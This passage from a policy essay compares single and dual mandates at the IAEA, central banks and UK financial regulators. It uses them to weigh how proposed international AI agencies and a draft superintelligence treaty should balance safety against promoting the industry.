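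In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Some of them probably asked for the help because they already wanted weapons, so the correlation doesn't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, but in either case the agency helped some countries that sought weapons.

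Many governments have since stopped giving their national nuclear regulators the job of promoting nuclear energy, but the IAEA still has both goals. This is less of a democratic problem than it would be in an independent national regulator, because a board of government representatives supervises the IAEA's staff and votes on its budget. Governments therefore bargain among themselves over how much weight to give each goal, though few voters could follow the bargaining.

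The safeguards goal is also measurable. Inspectors compare the nuclear material that a country declares with what they find. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It has no comparable figure for atomic energy's contribution to prosperity.

### An AI agency with the same two goals

A detailed proposal for copying this arrangement comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would have three tasks:

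1. develop common safety standards for frontier models;
2. monitor whether companies and countries follow them, eventually with inspections;
3. promote AI research and share access and benefits, for example by training people and helping countries to obtain computing infrastructure.

Belfield proposes an agency that would promote frontier AI development rather than try to prevent it. Its mandate adapts Article II of the IAEA Statute almost word for word. The agency would enlarge the contribution of frontier models to peace, health and prosperity while ensuring, as far as it could, that nobody developed or deployed them in an unsafe or insecure way.

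An international AI agency would face a sharper conflict between promotion and inspection than the IAEA usually does, because it would often be promoting the same models it inspected. A hospital can't make a bomb from the isotopes it uses to treat cancer, but a model that helps design vaccines may also help design a pathogen.

The agency would begin by checking whether companies had published the documents they promised and comparing those documents with the findings of independent testers. Later it could monitor data centres remotely, for example by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is being used for an undeclared training run. Inspectors could eventually visit the largest data centres to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield expects this to take a long time, noting that the IAEA adopted its model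 inspection agreement only about thirteen years after its founding.

These checks would show whether a company had hidden a training run or broken a promise, but not whether a model was safe enough. Belfield hopes governments will agree on risk thresholds at international AI summits and turn them into common standards. Until they do, the agency would have the same weakness as the American state laws, which let developers decide how safe their models must be.

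To make countries cooperate, Belfield proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. Only a few countries can make the chips or the machines that produce them. Old chips also soon become uncompetitive, so a country could not rely for long on chips it had stockpiled before breaking the rules.

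Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, because the US and China are generally hostile to each other, China objects to the existing export controls, and Western countries fear espionage. That would leave out one of the two main centres of frontier development. It would also be hard to tell whether members were withholding chips for safety or to keep their lead, and keeping their lead is effectively a third goal.

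Belfield expected the agency to grow out of cooperation between government testing institutes. This looks less likely now that the American institute has instructions to resist foreign regulation.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Other proposals start with a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

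In the draft's first article, each country promises not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The presumption gives inspectors limits they can check, since nobody could monitor the ban directly.

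The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes a model needs extra oversight. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Countries would have to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility, register it within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that someone training secretly on 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Those restrictions are harder to verify, and the treaty would rely on interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to check compliance.

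The proposal openly accepts major losses, including useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead. Governments would therefore settle the main trade-off themselves, as Tucker wants, before handing the work to officials.

The draft leaves some important choices open. The head of its technical body could exempt activities "deemed safe", such as training medical models, even above the ban's threshold, unless a member of the governing council vetoed the exemption. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve every training run in the middle range. The draft requires approved methods and access to the data, but it gives no full list of grounds for refusal, so an inspector could block a foreign competitor's project and cite safety. The draft also doesn't fix the conditions for ending the ban. It suggests, among others, a strong record in alignment research and expert agreement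 that the methods work, and leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. A treaty with one dominant goal could therefore acquire several more when governments discussed whether to lift the ban.

Monitoring also has a gap. A country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the governing council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve it unanimously, so each could block an inspection of its own data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The United States and China would also run their own verification, so they would not depend on the council, but smaller countries and the public would have to trust those two powers.

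### The UN's panel and Dialogue

Neither of these agencies exists. The UN has two much weaker AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established both. The UN says governments had committed to this at a 2024 summit.

The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual report summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could report, for example, that a certain safeguard halves the success rate of attacks on models, but should not recommend that governments require it.

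This restriction suits a body with such a broad subject. The panel has to choose which topics deserve attention, but it doesn't have to decide how much growth to give up for safety. This fits Tucker's advice for fields where politicians haven't agreed on a goal. Outsiders can easily check whether the report appears and whether its evidence is sound, but they can't easily check whether it makes anyone safer.

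The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and others for up to two days a year. Its overall purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides within and between countries. Safe AI is one of seven unranked subjects, alongside computing skills in poor countries, human rights and open-source software. The lack of ranking does little harm because the Dialogue makes no decisions. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in 2026, where it was to end with a summary by its two chairs. The chairs of the 2027 meeting in New York must go further and seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities.

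The resolution confines both bodies to non-military AI, whereas the IAEA's inspectors look for military use. This restriction keeps the arms race, one of the strongest pressures against caution, off the formal agenda. Both bodies are funded only through existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with credible independent oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework he wants as "globally inclusive". To achieve that, its supporters would have to persuade many governments whose countries have no frontier developer.

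### Would countries join for safety alone?

Many people doubt that such governments would accept inspections in return for safety alone. If they are right, a single safety goal would be clear but unattainable. Proposals tend to combine safety with material benefits. Belfield describes French recommendations for a World AI Organization with binding standards, a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, and a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the UN in September for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building", but wanted more practical solutions.

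Joining an international AI agency could cost a country more than it gains, even if the world as a whole benefits. Suppose a country has several large data centres but no frontier developer, and joining would cost it $50 million a year in inspections and lost customers. Its membership would make the world safer by an amount worth $500 million a year, but only $10 million of that would go to its own citizens. A government that looked only after its own citizens would stay out and still benefit from the safety the members produced. To bring it in, the agency would have to offer benefits worth at least $40 million a year that non-members couldn't get.

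But that something could be a threat instead of a shared benefit. In this example, threatening to cut off the country's access to advanced chips would work equally well if losing access would cost it $40 million a year. Belfield relies heavily on that threat. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use economic sanctions where these were not enough. So the claim that countries will join only if the agency shares benefits is too strong, at least while a few governments control the supply of chips.

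The Chemical Weapons Convention is also evidence against it. Almost every country has joined, although the convention mainly aims to abolish a class of weapons and restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. But few governments still wanted chemical weapons, while nearly all want AI, so the nuclear bargain is probably the closer precedent.

Threats also have drawbacks. Belfield admits that a chip agreement could face the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly allows some countries to have a technology and denies it to others. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object. A government that joined under pressure would also have little reason to help inspectors find hidden chips.

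The agency may not need these countries at first. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. An agreement could therefore start with the American and Chinese governments, which don't need development aid and would join mainly for the assurance that the other had stopped too. Other countries would soon matter more, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, training the same model would take one twenty-seventh as much computing after three years, and many more governments could afford it.

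### Separate bodies for safety and benefits

Even if countries insist on benefits, one agency doesn't have to handle both inspection and promotion. Governments split the nuclear rules into separate agreements for the IAEA, non-proliferation and arms control, and Scher and colleagues expect something similar for AI. Belfield also separates the chip agreement from the agency, but keeps inspection and promotion together in the agency.

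The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer by phasing out listed chemicals on a fixed schedule, may be a better precedent. China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. The money goes through a fund with its own executive committee and secretariat, which keeps spending decisions separate from the phase-out schedule. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and every UN member has since joined.

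An AI treaty could likewise create an inspectorate whose only goal was safety and a fund whose only goal was access. Outsiders could judge the inspectorate by how many data centres it checked and what it found, and the fund by how many people gained useful AI services. The fund could pay for the use of models that had passed inspection, which would add much less danger than giving countries the means to train their own. Governments would still have to decide how much to spend on each body, but they would do this openly, in the treaty and its budgets.

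Poorer countries could reasonably object that rich ones might cut the fund once inspections had begun, which is another problem of credible commitment. Within a single agency, poorer members can at least resist a larger inspection budget until the assistance arrives. The Montreal Protocol deals with the problem by acknowledging that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money. Copying that clause would be risky for AI, because a dispute over funding could become an excuse for a dangerous training run. Requiring rich members to pay several years' contributions in advance would be safer.

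## Central banks with one goal and with two

Central banks provide some of the best evidence on how much the number of goals matters, because many of them do nearly the same job under different mandates. Their main tool is a short-term interest rate. When a central bank raises it, borrowing costs more and people and companies spend less, which slows the rise in prices but also puts some people out of work. American law ranks jobs and stable prices equally, while British and European law put stable prices first.

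### The Federal Reserve's three goals

Congress gave the Federal Reserve, or Fed, its present mandate in 1977. *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* requires the Fed to keep money and credit growing in line with the economy's long-run capacity, so as to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Economists call this a dual mandate although it lists three goals. The Fed's *Monetary Policy* explains that interest rates tend to settle at moderate levels if prices are stable and people who want a job can find one.

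The law does not quantify, rank or weight these goals. Congress had considered being more specific. The Richmond Fed (2011) recounts that Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted explicit employment goals, government-provided jobs whenever the country missed them, and a larger role for the president in monetary policy. A separate law of 1978 did set national targets, including 4% unemployment by 1983, but it required the Fed only to report how its plans related to them. Unemployment was still above 8% at the end of 1983.

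### How the Fed has reinterpreted its mandate

The Fed formally adopted a numerical goal for the first time in January 2012, when its rate-setting committee set an inflation target of 2% a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Revised Monetary Policy Strategy Statement* (2020). Tucker likes the number, but in the Mercatus Center interview *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, he gives the American system a "half-pass" for its goal because the Fed chose the target itself. People told him that the Fed had consulted Congress behind the scenes, and he replied that in a democracy this discussion should happen in the open.

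The committee has never set a matching target for employment. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) defines maximum employment as the highest level that the economy can sustain "in a context of price stability", and adds that nobody can measure that level directly. This definition gives prices a little priority, since employment high enough to push up inflation counts as above the maximum. But it doesn't settle how many jobs to give up, or for how long, once inflation is already too high. The committee promises "a balanced approach" to such conflicts but doesn't define what that means.

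In 2020 the committee changed its reading of both main goals, as the Federal Reserve's *Guide to changes in the 2020 Statement on Longer-Run Goals* (2020) shows line by line. It had previously tried to correct "deviations" of employment from the maximum in either direction, but now it would correct only "shortfalls". If unemployment fell below the level that economists thought sustainable while inflation stayed at 2%, this was no longer a reason to raise interest rates before prices accelerated. The committee also decided to aim for inflation that averages 2% over time, so it would let prices rise somewhat faster after several years of low inflation. And it deleted policymakers' median estimate of normal unemployment, which was 4.4% in the previous version and had been the closest thing in the statement to an employment target.

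The Fed reversed much of this in August 2025. Jerome Powell, then its chair, announced that it had dropped the plan to make up for past low inflation, according to Kitco's *Fed's Powell announces policy framework tweaks for changed economic landscape* (2025). The Fed also dropped the word "shortfalls". Brookings' *The Fed does listen* quotes Powell as saying the Fed never meant it as a promise "to ignore labor market tightness", although many people took it as a sign that the Fed would be quicker to cut rates than to raise them.

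Each change was partly technical. By 2020, for example, the committee expected interest rates to hit their lower limit more often, which makes recessions harder to fight. But the changes also affected how much inflation the Fed would risk for the sake of jobs, and Congress voted on none of them. Employ America (2025), an advocacy group, urged the Fed to keep the "shortfalls" wording, a week before the Fed removed it. When people lobby a central bank over how much weight to give unemployment, the legislature has probably left too much of that decision to the bank.

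### A formula for the weight

Economists often describe a central bank's aims with a loss function, a formula that scores how bad an outcome is. The standard one is:

L = (inflation − 2)² + λ(unemployment − natural rate)²

The natural rate is the lowest unemployment rate that the economy can sustain without inflation speeding up. Because misses are squared, missing a target by two points is four times as bad as missing it by one. λ (lambda) is the weight on unemployment. When λ is 1, a point of excess unemployment is as bad as a point of excess inflation.

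Take an invented case in which the natural rate is 4% and the central bank can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss if λ = 0.25 | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4% | 4% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 3% | 5% | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| Tight | 2% | 6% | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The best policy is the one with the lowest loss, which is the tight policy at a weight of 0.25, the middle one at 1 and the loose one at 4. More generally, the tight policy is best for any weight below one third, and the loose policy for any weight above three. In an American labour force of about 170 million, the tight policy would leave roughly 3.4 million more people unemployed than the loose one. Everyone in this example agrees on the facts, including what each policy would do, and the law Congress wrote allows all three policies.

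Some economists have tried to calculate λ from models of how inflation and lost output affect people's welfare. Older models often gave economic activity a very low weight. Debortoli, Kim, Lindé and colleagues (2019) found in *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* that the weight on activity should be high, sometimes higher than the weight on inflation. Because the answer depends on the model, a legislature couldn't avoid the decision by asking experts for the correct number. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, used equal weights in illustrations in 2012, but the committee has never adopted a weight.

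The Fed's reinterpretations changed this formula. Counting only "shortfalls" removes the unemployment term whenever unemployment is below the natural rate, and averaging replaces current inflation with its average over several years.

### Demand shocks and supply shocks

The weight λ often makes no difference to the direction of policy. Suppose households become nervous and cut their spending, which economists call a demand shock. Companies sell less, so they lay off workers and raise prices more slowly, and the economy ends up with 1% inflation and 6% unemployment. If an interest rate cut then moves inflation to 2% and unemployment to 4%, the loss falls to zero whatever λ is. In a boom, higher rates likewise reduce inflation and bring unemployment back up to a sustainable level.

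A supply shock is different because it raises both inflation and unemployment. If a war makes oil scarce, companies' costs rise, so they charge more and produce less. The central bank can't produce oil, so it can bring inflation down quickly only by making unemployment worse. This is the situation in the table, where the bank has to give inflation some weight relative to unemployment, whether or not anyone states that weight.

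The United States has had several such shocks recently. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) describes how the Fed treated the price increases from tariffs and from American military operations in Iran as one-offs that did not require higher interest rates. That made a recession less likely but delayed the return to 2% inflation. According to the report, published in May, it is unknown whether the Fed would have acted differently if price stability had been its only goal.

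The committee raised rates in September 2026 by a vote of 12–0 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) from that meeting put inflation at 3.8% and unemployment at 4.1%. The Fed's staff blamed higher inflation mostly on past tariffs, energy costs and technology demand from companies building AI infrastructure.

The formula suggests why such a vote could be unanimous. If the natural rate is about 4%, unemployment was close to its ideal level, and because the formula squares the gap, the first small increase adds very little to the loss. Moving from 3.8% inflation and 4% unemployment to 3.7% and 4.1% would reduce the loss for any weight below 35, so members with very different weights could still have agreed to tighten policy a little.

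They agreed less on what to do next. In October the committee left its rate at 3.75% to 4%, with two members voting for an increase. Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, also recalls a stranger vote from October 2025, when the labour market was weakening and inflation was above target. Stephen Miran wanted a larger cut than the committee made, and Jeff Schmid wanted no cut at all. Both positions were consistent with the mandate. The two men may have made different forecasts, weighted the goals differently, or both, and the votes alone don't show which.

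Tucker thinks a clear objective prevents this confusion. In the interview with the Mercatus Center, he recalls that the Bank of England's committee never discussed its objective, so members knew that their disagreements were about the economic outlook and did not come from "trying to achieve slightly different things".

### Ranked goals in Britain and the eurozone

The Bank of England must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. Parliament wrote this ranking into law in 1998 but left the inflation target to the Treasury, which currently sets it at 2%. A minister therefore chooses the target in public, and the Bank's officials choose the interest rate. The law also limits which target the minister can choose. Tucker points out that someone could challenge a 10% target in court, because 10% inflation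 isn't price stability.

The EU treaties rank the goals of the European Central Bank (ECB) in a similar way. Its primary objective is price stability, and it must support the EU's general economic policies "without prejudice" to that objective. But the ECB chose its own inflation target, as the Fed did. It aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%" from 2003 and changed this to a plain 2% in 2021. Correcting the mandate would also be much harder for Europe's politicians than for Britain's, since every member state must agree to a treaty change.

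Taken literally, a ranking means that λ is almost zero. The bank would choose the tight policy in the table even if reaching 2% inflation meant 12% unemployment. No major central bank behaves like this. In September 2011 British inflation reached 5.2%, more than double the target, while unemployment was about 8%. The Bank of England kept its interest rate at 0.5%, and in October it resumed buying government bonds to stimulate the economy. It expected inflation to fall once the effects of a tax increase and higher energy prices had passed, and within a year inflation was down to 2.2%.

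The Bank could do this lawfully because, although its target applies at all times, the Treasury accepts that shocks will push inflation away from it and that returning too fast can do unnecessary damage. Officials still weigh jobs against prices when they decide how fast to return. Ranking the goals narrows this choice, because employment may affect the speed of the return but can't justify settling permanently for 4% inflation. Officials must also explain their choice publicly. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor, the finance minister, explaining why it missed and how long the Bank expects the return to take.

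The results don't clearly favour either type of mandate. The Congressional Research Service calculates that inflation averaged 2.1% a year in the United States and 1.7% in the eurozone from 2000 to 2020, and 4.5% and 4.2% from 2021 to 2025. Japan and Switzerland, where price stability also comes first, had lower inflation than either, but both had periods of unwanted falling prices. Unemployment was lower in Japan and Switzerland than in the United States but higher in the eurozone, so the comparison doesn't show that a dual mandate protects jobs. There are so few economies in the comparison, and they differ in so many other ways, that a modest effect of the mandate could easily go unnoticed.

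### New Zealand's reversal

New Zealand comes closer to an experiment because it changed the mandate of the same central bank twice. It pioneered inflation targeting after a 1989 law made price stability the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's main goal. In March 2018 a new Labour-led government added "maximum sustainable employment" through an agreement with the governor, and Parliament then put the second goal into law. In December 2023 a new National-led government removed the employment goal, after inflation had peaked above 7%.

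In November 2022 the Reserve Bank reviewed its own decisions and concluded that the employment goal had made little difference, mainly because both goals had usually called for the same interest rate. A central bank has an interest in defending its record, but its conclusion is also what one would expect from a period of mostly demand shocks. Graeme Wheeler, a former governor, and Bryce Wilkinson were more critical, arguing in *How Central Bank Mistakes after 2019 Led to Inflation* (2022) that broader mandates had helped distract central banks from inflation.

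One way to test this is to look at how soon central banks raised interest rates after the pandemic:

| Central bank | Legal rank of employment | First increase | Latest consumer price inflation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Equal to prices | October 2021 | 3.3% |
| Bank of England | Below prices | December 2021 | 5.1% |
| Federal Reserve | Equal to prices | March 2022 | 7.9% |
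| European Central Bank | Below prices | July 2022 | 8.6% |

New Zealand's Reserve Bank raised interest rates nine months before the ECB, despite its dual mandate. Other things, probably including forecasts, clearly mattered more than the mandate. New Zealand also had a housing boom, and the eurozone had a slower recovery. The mandate may still have had some effect, since the Reserve Bank might have moved even earlier with a single goal.

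The bank's later conduct fits this too. In August 2024, after employment had been removed from its mandate, it cut its interest rate although the latest inflation figure was 3.3%, above its target range of 1% to 3%. The economy was weak and the bank expected inflation to keep falling. Even a central bank whose only goal is stable prices has a reason to watch unemployment, because a weak labour market usually means lower inflation later.

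Congress may soon have the same argument. The *Price Stability Act of 2026*, which a House committee reported in June, would remove maximum employment from the Fed's mandate. The Congressional Research Service says the change might matter less than some people think. It attributes the Fed's slow response to inflation in 2021 mostly to a bad forecast, which a central bank with a single goal could also have made. In June 2021, Fed leaders projected inflation of 1.6% to 2.5% for 2022, and the actual figure was 6.6%.

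That is probably right about the main cause, but it slightly understates the mandate's role. In September 2020 the Fed promised to keep rates near zero until employment reached its maximum, and it did so throughout 2021. However, the promise came from the Fed's own reading of the mandate and was not required by Congress.

New Zealand's reversal was at least democratic, since two elected governments disagreed about employment and each got Parliament to change the law. The practical effect was probably small. The Fed made changes that may have mattered more, and it did so without a vote in Congress.

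### Do monthly figures make up for the missing weight?

Defenders of the dual mandate can argue that it works well enough without a stated weight, because the government publishes figures for both goals every month and the Fed explains its decisions in public. The committee publishes detailed minutes and its votes, including who dissented and why. The chair holds press conferences and testifies before Congress. Everyone can see when inflation is too high. Kevin Warsh, the current chair, acknowledged in the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that inflation had been above target for "close to 6 years".

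This argument is strong for inflation but weaker for employment. The government measures unemployment every month, but nobody measures maximum employment. When unemployment is 4%, the labour market is too tight if the natural rate is 4.4% and too weak if it is 3.6%, and respectable economists could defend either estimate. An official who cares more about jobs than the public does could choose a low estimate of the natural rate, and the difference in values would look like a technical disagreement.

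Even published figures can be hard to interpret, as the US jobs report for November shows. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that about 178,000 people had left the workforce. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", while others were alarmed. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and that the government took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October.

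Inflation figures are easier to interpret, but they also depend on method. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the index that the Fed uses, introduced a new method at the end of September 2026. The Fed's staff estimated that it would lower August's inflation figure from 3.8% to 3.6% without any change in what people paid. The difference was small compared with the gap between inflation and the Fed's target. Marketplace's *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes* (2026) reports that inflation under the new method was back at 3.8% by October. It also helps that the Fed doesn't produce the figures people use to judge it.

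Public explanation has a similar limit. The committee promises a "timely" return to 2% inflation but gives no date, so nobody can say when it has broken the promise. One economist told Gioino that the October decision was "a bit hard to square" with the Fed's repeated pledge to restore price stability. The decision may have reflected concern for jobs, a belief that September's tightening needed time to work, or a forecast that the supply shocks would fade. Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) describes policymakers as divided over whether the shocks are temporary. If the Fed published the weight it gives each goal, outsiders could distinguish a bad forecast from an unpopular choice between the goals.

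Monthly figures therefore help the public notice problems quickly, but they don't fully show whether officials made a mistake or accepted the result. The dual mandate probably survives this weakness because the two goals conflict only some of the time, and because a central bank can correct its errors. If it sets interest rates too low, it can raise them at its next meeting, about six weeks later. Its ability to favour jobs is also limited. Most economists think that higher inflation can't permanently lower unemployment, so a central bank that keeps trying ends up with more inflation and no more jobs.

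### What AI safety lacks

An AI regulator with equal duties to prevent catastrophe and promote the industry would be in a much worse position than the Fed, which has good data on inflation and disputed data on employment. The AI regulator would have good data on the industry's growth but, because catastrophes are rare, almost none on safety, so it could show success by favouring the industry.

The goals would also conflict more often. Some measures, such as protecting a model from theft, serve both, like the response to a demand shock. But choosing between longer testing and an earlier release is more like responding to a supply shock, and that choice comes up with every important model. The unstated weight given to each goal would therefore decide far more cases than it does at the Fed.

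Errors would also be harder to correct. Several years of 4% inflation make people poorer, but the central bank can still bring inflation down afterwards. If a regulator lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers needed to run it), copies will spread and no later decision can recall them. There is also no equivalent of the long-run limit on inflation. A regulator could keep trading safety for growth for years, without apparent harm, until a disaster happened.

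Central banks also benefit from many outside economists who have decades of data and can criticise a decision within hours. AI safety has many capable outside researchers, but they often can't see the models and test results a regulator would rely on. If legislators made the regulator publish its votes and its risk estimate for each model, outsiders could at least compare how much risk officials accepted from one case to the next.

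## Financial regulators told to support growth

Britain's financial regulators are a closer parallel than the Bank of England's rate-setters to an AI regulator that also has to promote the industry. Both have ranked goals, but the rate-setters' first goal is an inflation target, which anyone can check against a published figure. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for how safe the banks are, and the financial regulators' second goal is to help the same industry compete.

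### Competitiveness before the 2008 crisis

From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised British banks, insurers and markets. Its four objectives concerned market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and financial crime. The law also listed seven matters to which the FSA had to "have regard", including the desirability of maintaining Britain's competitive position. The FSA therefore had to consider competitiveness but could decide against it, which made this about as weak as a promotional goal can be.

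Northern Rock failed in 2007 and the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in 2008. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chair that autumn, told MPs that politicians had pressed the agency to be less intrusive. The FSA's 2011 report on RBS also described political pressure for "light touch" regulation. The Treasury's 2010 plan to replace the FSA named "excessive concern for competitiveness" as a likely cause of the regulatory failure. In 2013 two regulators replaced the FSA, and neither inherited the competitiveness clause. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals with how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for keeping banks and insurers sound.

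It is hard to say how much the clause mattered. Tony Blair complained in 2005 that respectable companies saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business", and he could have said so without the clause. American regulators had no matching clause and missed many of the same dangers. I think this record is too weak to blame the wording for the pressure, but the wording probably made the pressure harder to refuse.

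### What "secondary" means in the 2023 law

Parliament brought the goal back ten years later in a stronger form. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* gives both regulators a secondary objective of facilitating the international competitiveness of the British economy, "including in particular the financial services sector", and its growth in the medium to long term. They must advance this objective "so far as reasonably possible". Insurance Post's *FCA and PRA to be given secondary growth and competitiveness objective* reports that insurers' trade bodies had wanted more.

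The growth duty applies only when a regulator is already acting in a way that advances its main objectives. For the PRA, the main one is the safety and soundness of firms. Suppose the PRA is choosing among three versions of a rule:

| Version | Yearly chance that a large bank fails (now 1%) | Yearly cost to banks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | £400 million |
| B | 0.6% | £100 million |
| C | 1.1% | None |

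The ranking excludes version C, which makes banks less safe, but it doesn't clearly settle the choice between A and B. If growth can only break ties, as in Tucker's lexicographic order, the PRA must choose A. But B also advances safety, and it does more for growth, so an official could reasonably read the Act as favouring B. Under another section, the PRA need not prevent every firm from failing. That rules out a goal of zero risk, but Parliament didn't specify how many failures would be too many.

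The Act sets one outside limit on the growth objective, which the regulators may pursue only "subject to aligning with relevant international standards". For banks, these are mainly the Basel standards, which set minimum levels of capital, the money from shareholders and similar investors that absorbs a bank's losses. GlobalCapital's editorial *FCA and PRA's growth objective is not fit for purpose* calls the objective ill thought out and says the government should clarify or scrap it.

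### Pressure from ministers and the House of Lords

The Treasury can send the regulators recommendations but can't dictate their rules. In November 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, asked them to embed the growth objective fully and to consider how they could enable "informed and responsible risk-taking", according to A&O Shearman's *Mansion House* (2024). Reeves also said that she and the City minister were "constantly asking regulators" what they were doing in practice to meet the objective, according to Uhlig's *Rachel Reeves urges financial regulators to stimulate UK economic growth*.

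A House of Lords committee also urged regulators to support growth. Its 2025 report, *Growing Pains*, asked the PRA to consider a more tailored alternative to the Basel standards for banks that lend only in Britain, and argued that the Act's reference to international standards did not forbid this. The committee wanted a supervisory culture that was "not unduly risk-averse", more staff exchanges with regulated firms and better measures of growth. According to A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth* (2025), the committee was dissatisfied with the Treasury's answer and sent a formal response in October 2025. In December the Treasury reaffirmed its commitment to the objective.

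The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, seems to have welcomed the new goal. The City of London Corporation's *Regulating for growth* quotes him calling it "liberating" and saying it had led to a more candid conversation "about our collective risk appetite". Tucker wants legislators to settle society's appetite for risk before they delegate. The Act started this conversation but left the question unsettled, so ministers and officials have continued to discuss it in letters and speeches.

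In 2026 the government went further with a new Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would shorten the legal deadlines for many of the regulators' decisions, according to a minister in the debate on Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*. Deloitte's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes a plan to scale back the many other matters the regulators must have regard to, such as the national target for cutting carbon emissions. These would guide long-term strategy but otherwise carry less weight. This would simplify the mandate, but it would also leave fewer considerations to weigh against growth. Norman's *Peers round on Labour for ‘eliminating’ financial watchdog oversight* (2026) reports that some peers objected that the bill dropped the Lords' oversight of the regulators. A separate Regulating for Growth Bill is meant to strengthen the growth duty on key regulators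 generally, though its description doesn't mention financial services, according to Mondaq.

The emphasis may depend on who is chancellor. John Healey, who has since replaced Reeves, complained in September that accountability for the economy had passed to a "thicket of arms-length bodies and regulators" (Corry and Bevan, 2026, *Does the Chancellor have a new approach to regional growth?*). A month later, a consumer advocate urged Healey to give the FCA back some of its power to protect consumers (Daley, 2026, *Why the new chancellor must rebalance growth and consumer protection*). A law that clearly ranked the regulator's objectives and defined a level of protection would leave a new chancellor much less to rebalance.

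### Measuring growth by the speed of approvals

The 2023 Act required each regulator to report on how it was advancing growth after one year and again after two. Since then the Lords committee has asked for updates. In a June 2026 letter, the PRA's departing chief executive, Sam Woods (2026), reported many measurable changes. The average decision on a senior manager's appointment took 28 days, down from 62 about a year earlier. The first cuts to banks' reporting duties should save them about £26 million a year. More than 65 of roughly 80 eligible small lenders had opted for a simpler set of rules.

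These figures measure what the PRA does for firms rather than growth, and Woods admits that the link between his kind of regulation and the wider economy "is not yet fully understood". The PRA agreed its metrics with the Treasury and chose factors within its own control. That is fair to the regulator, but it means the PRA could meet all of them without adding anything to national income. It has since added three metrics and retired three others that gave little insight or repeated figures published elsewhere.

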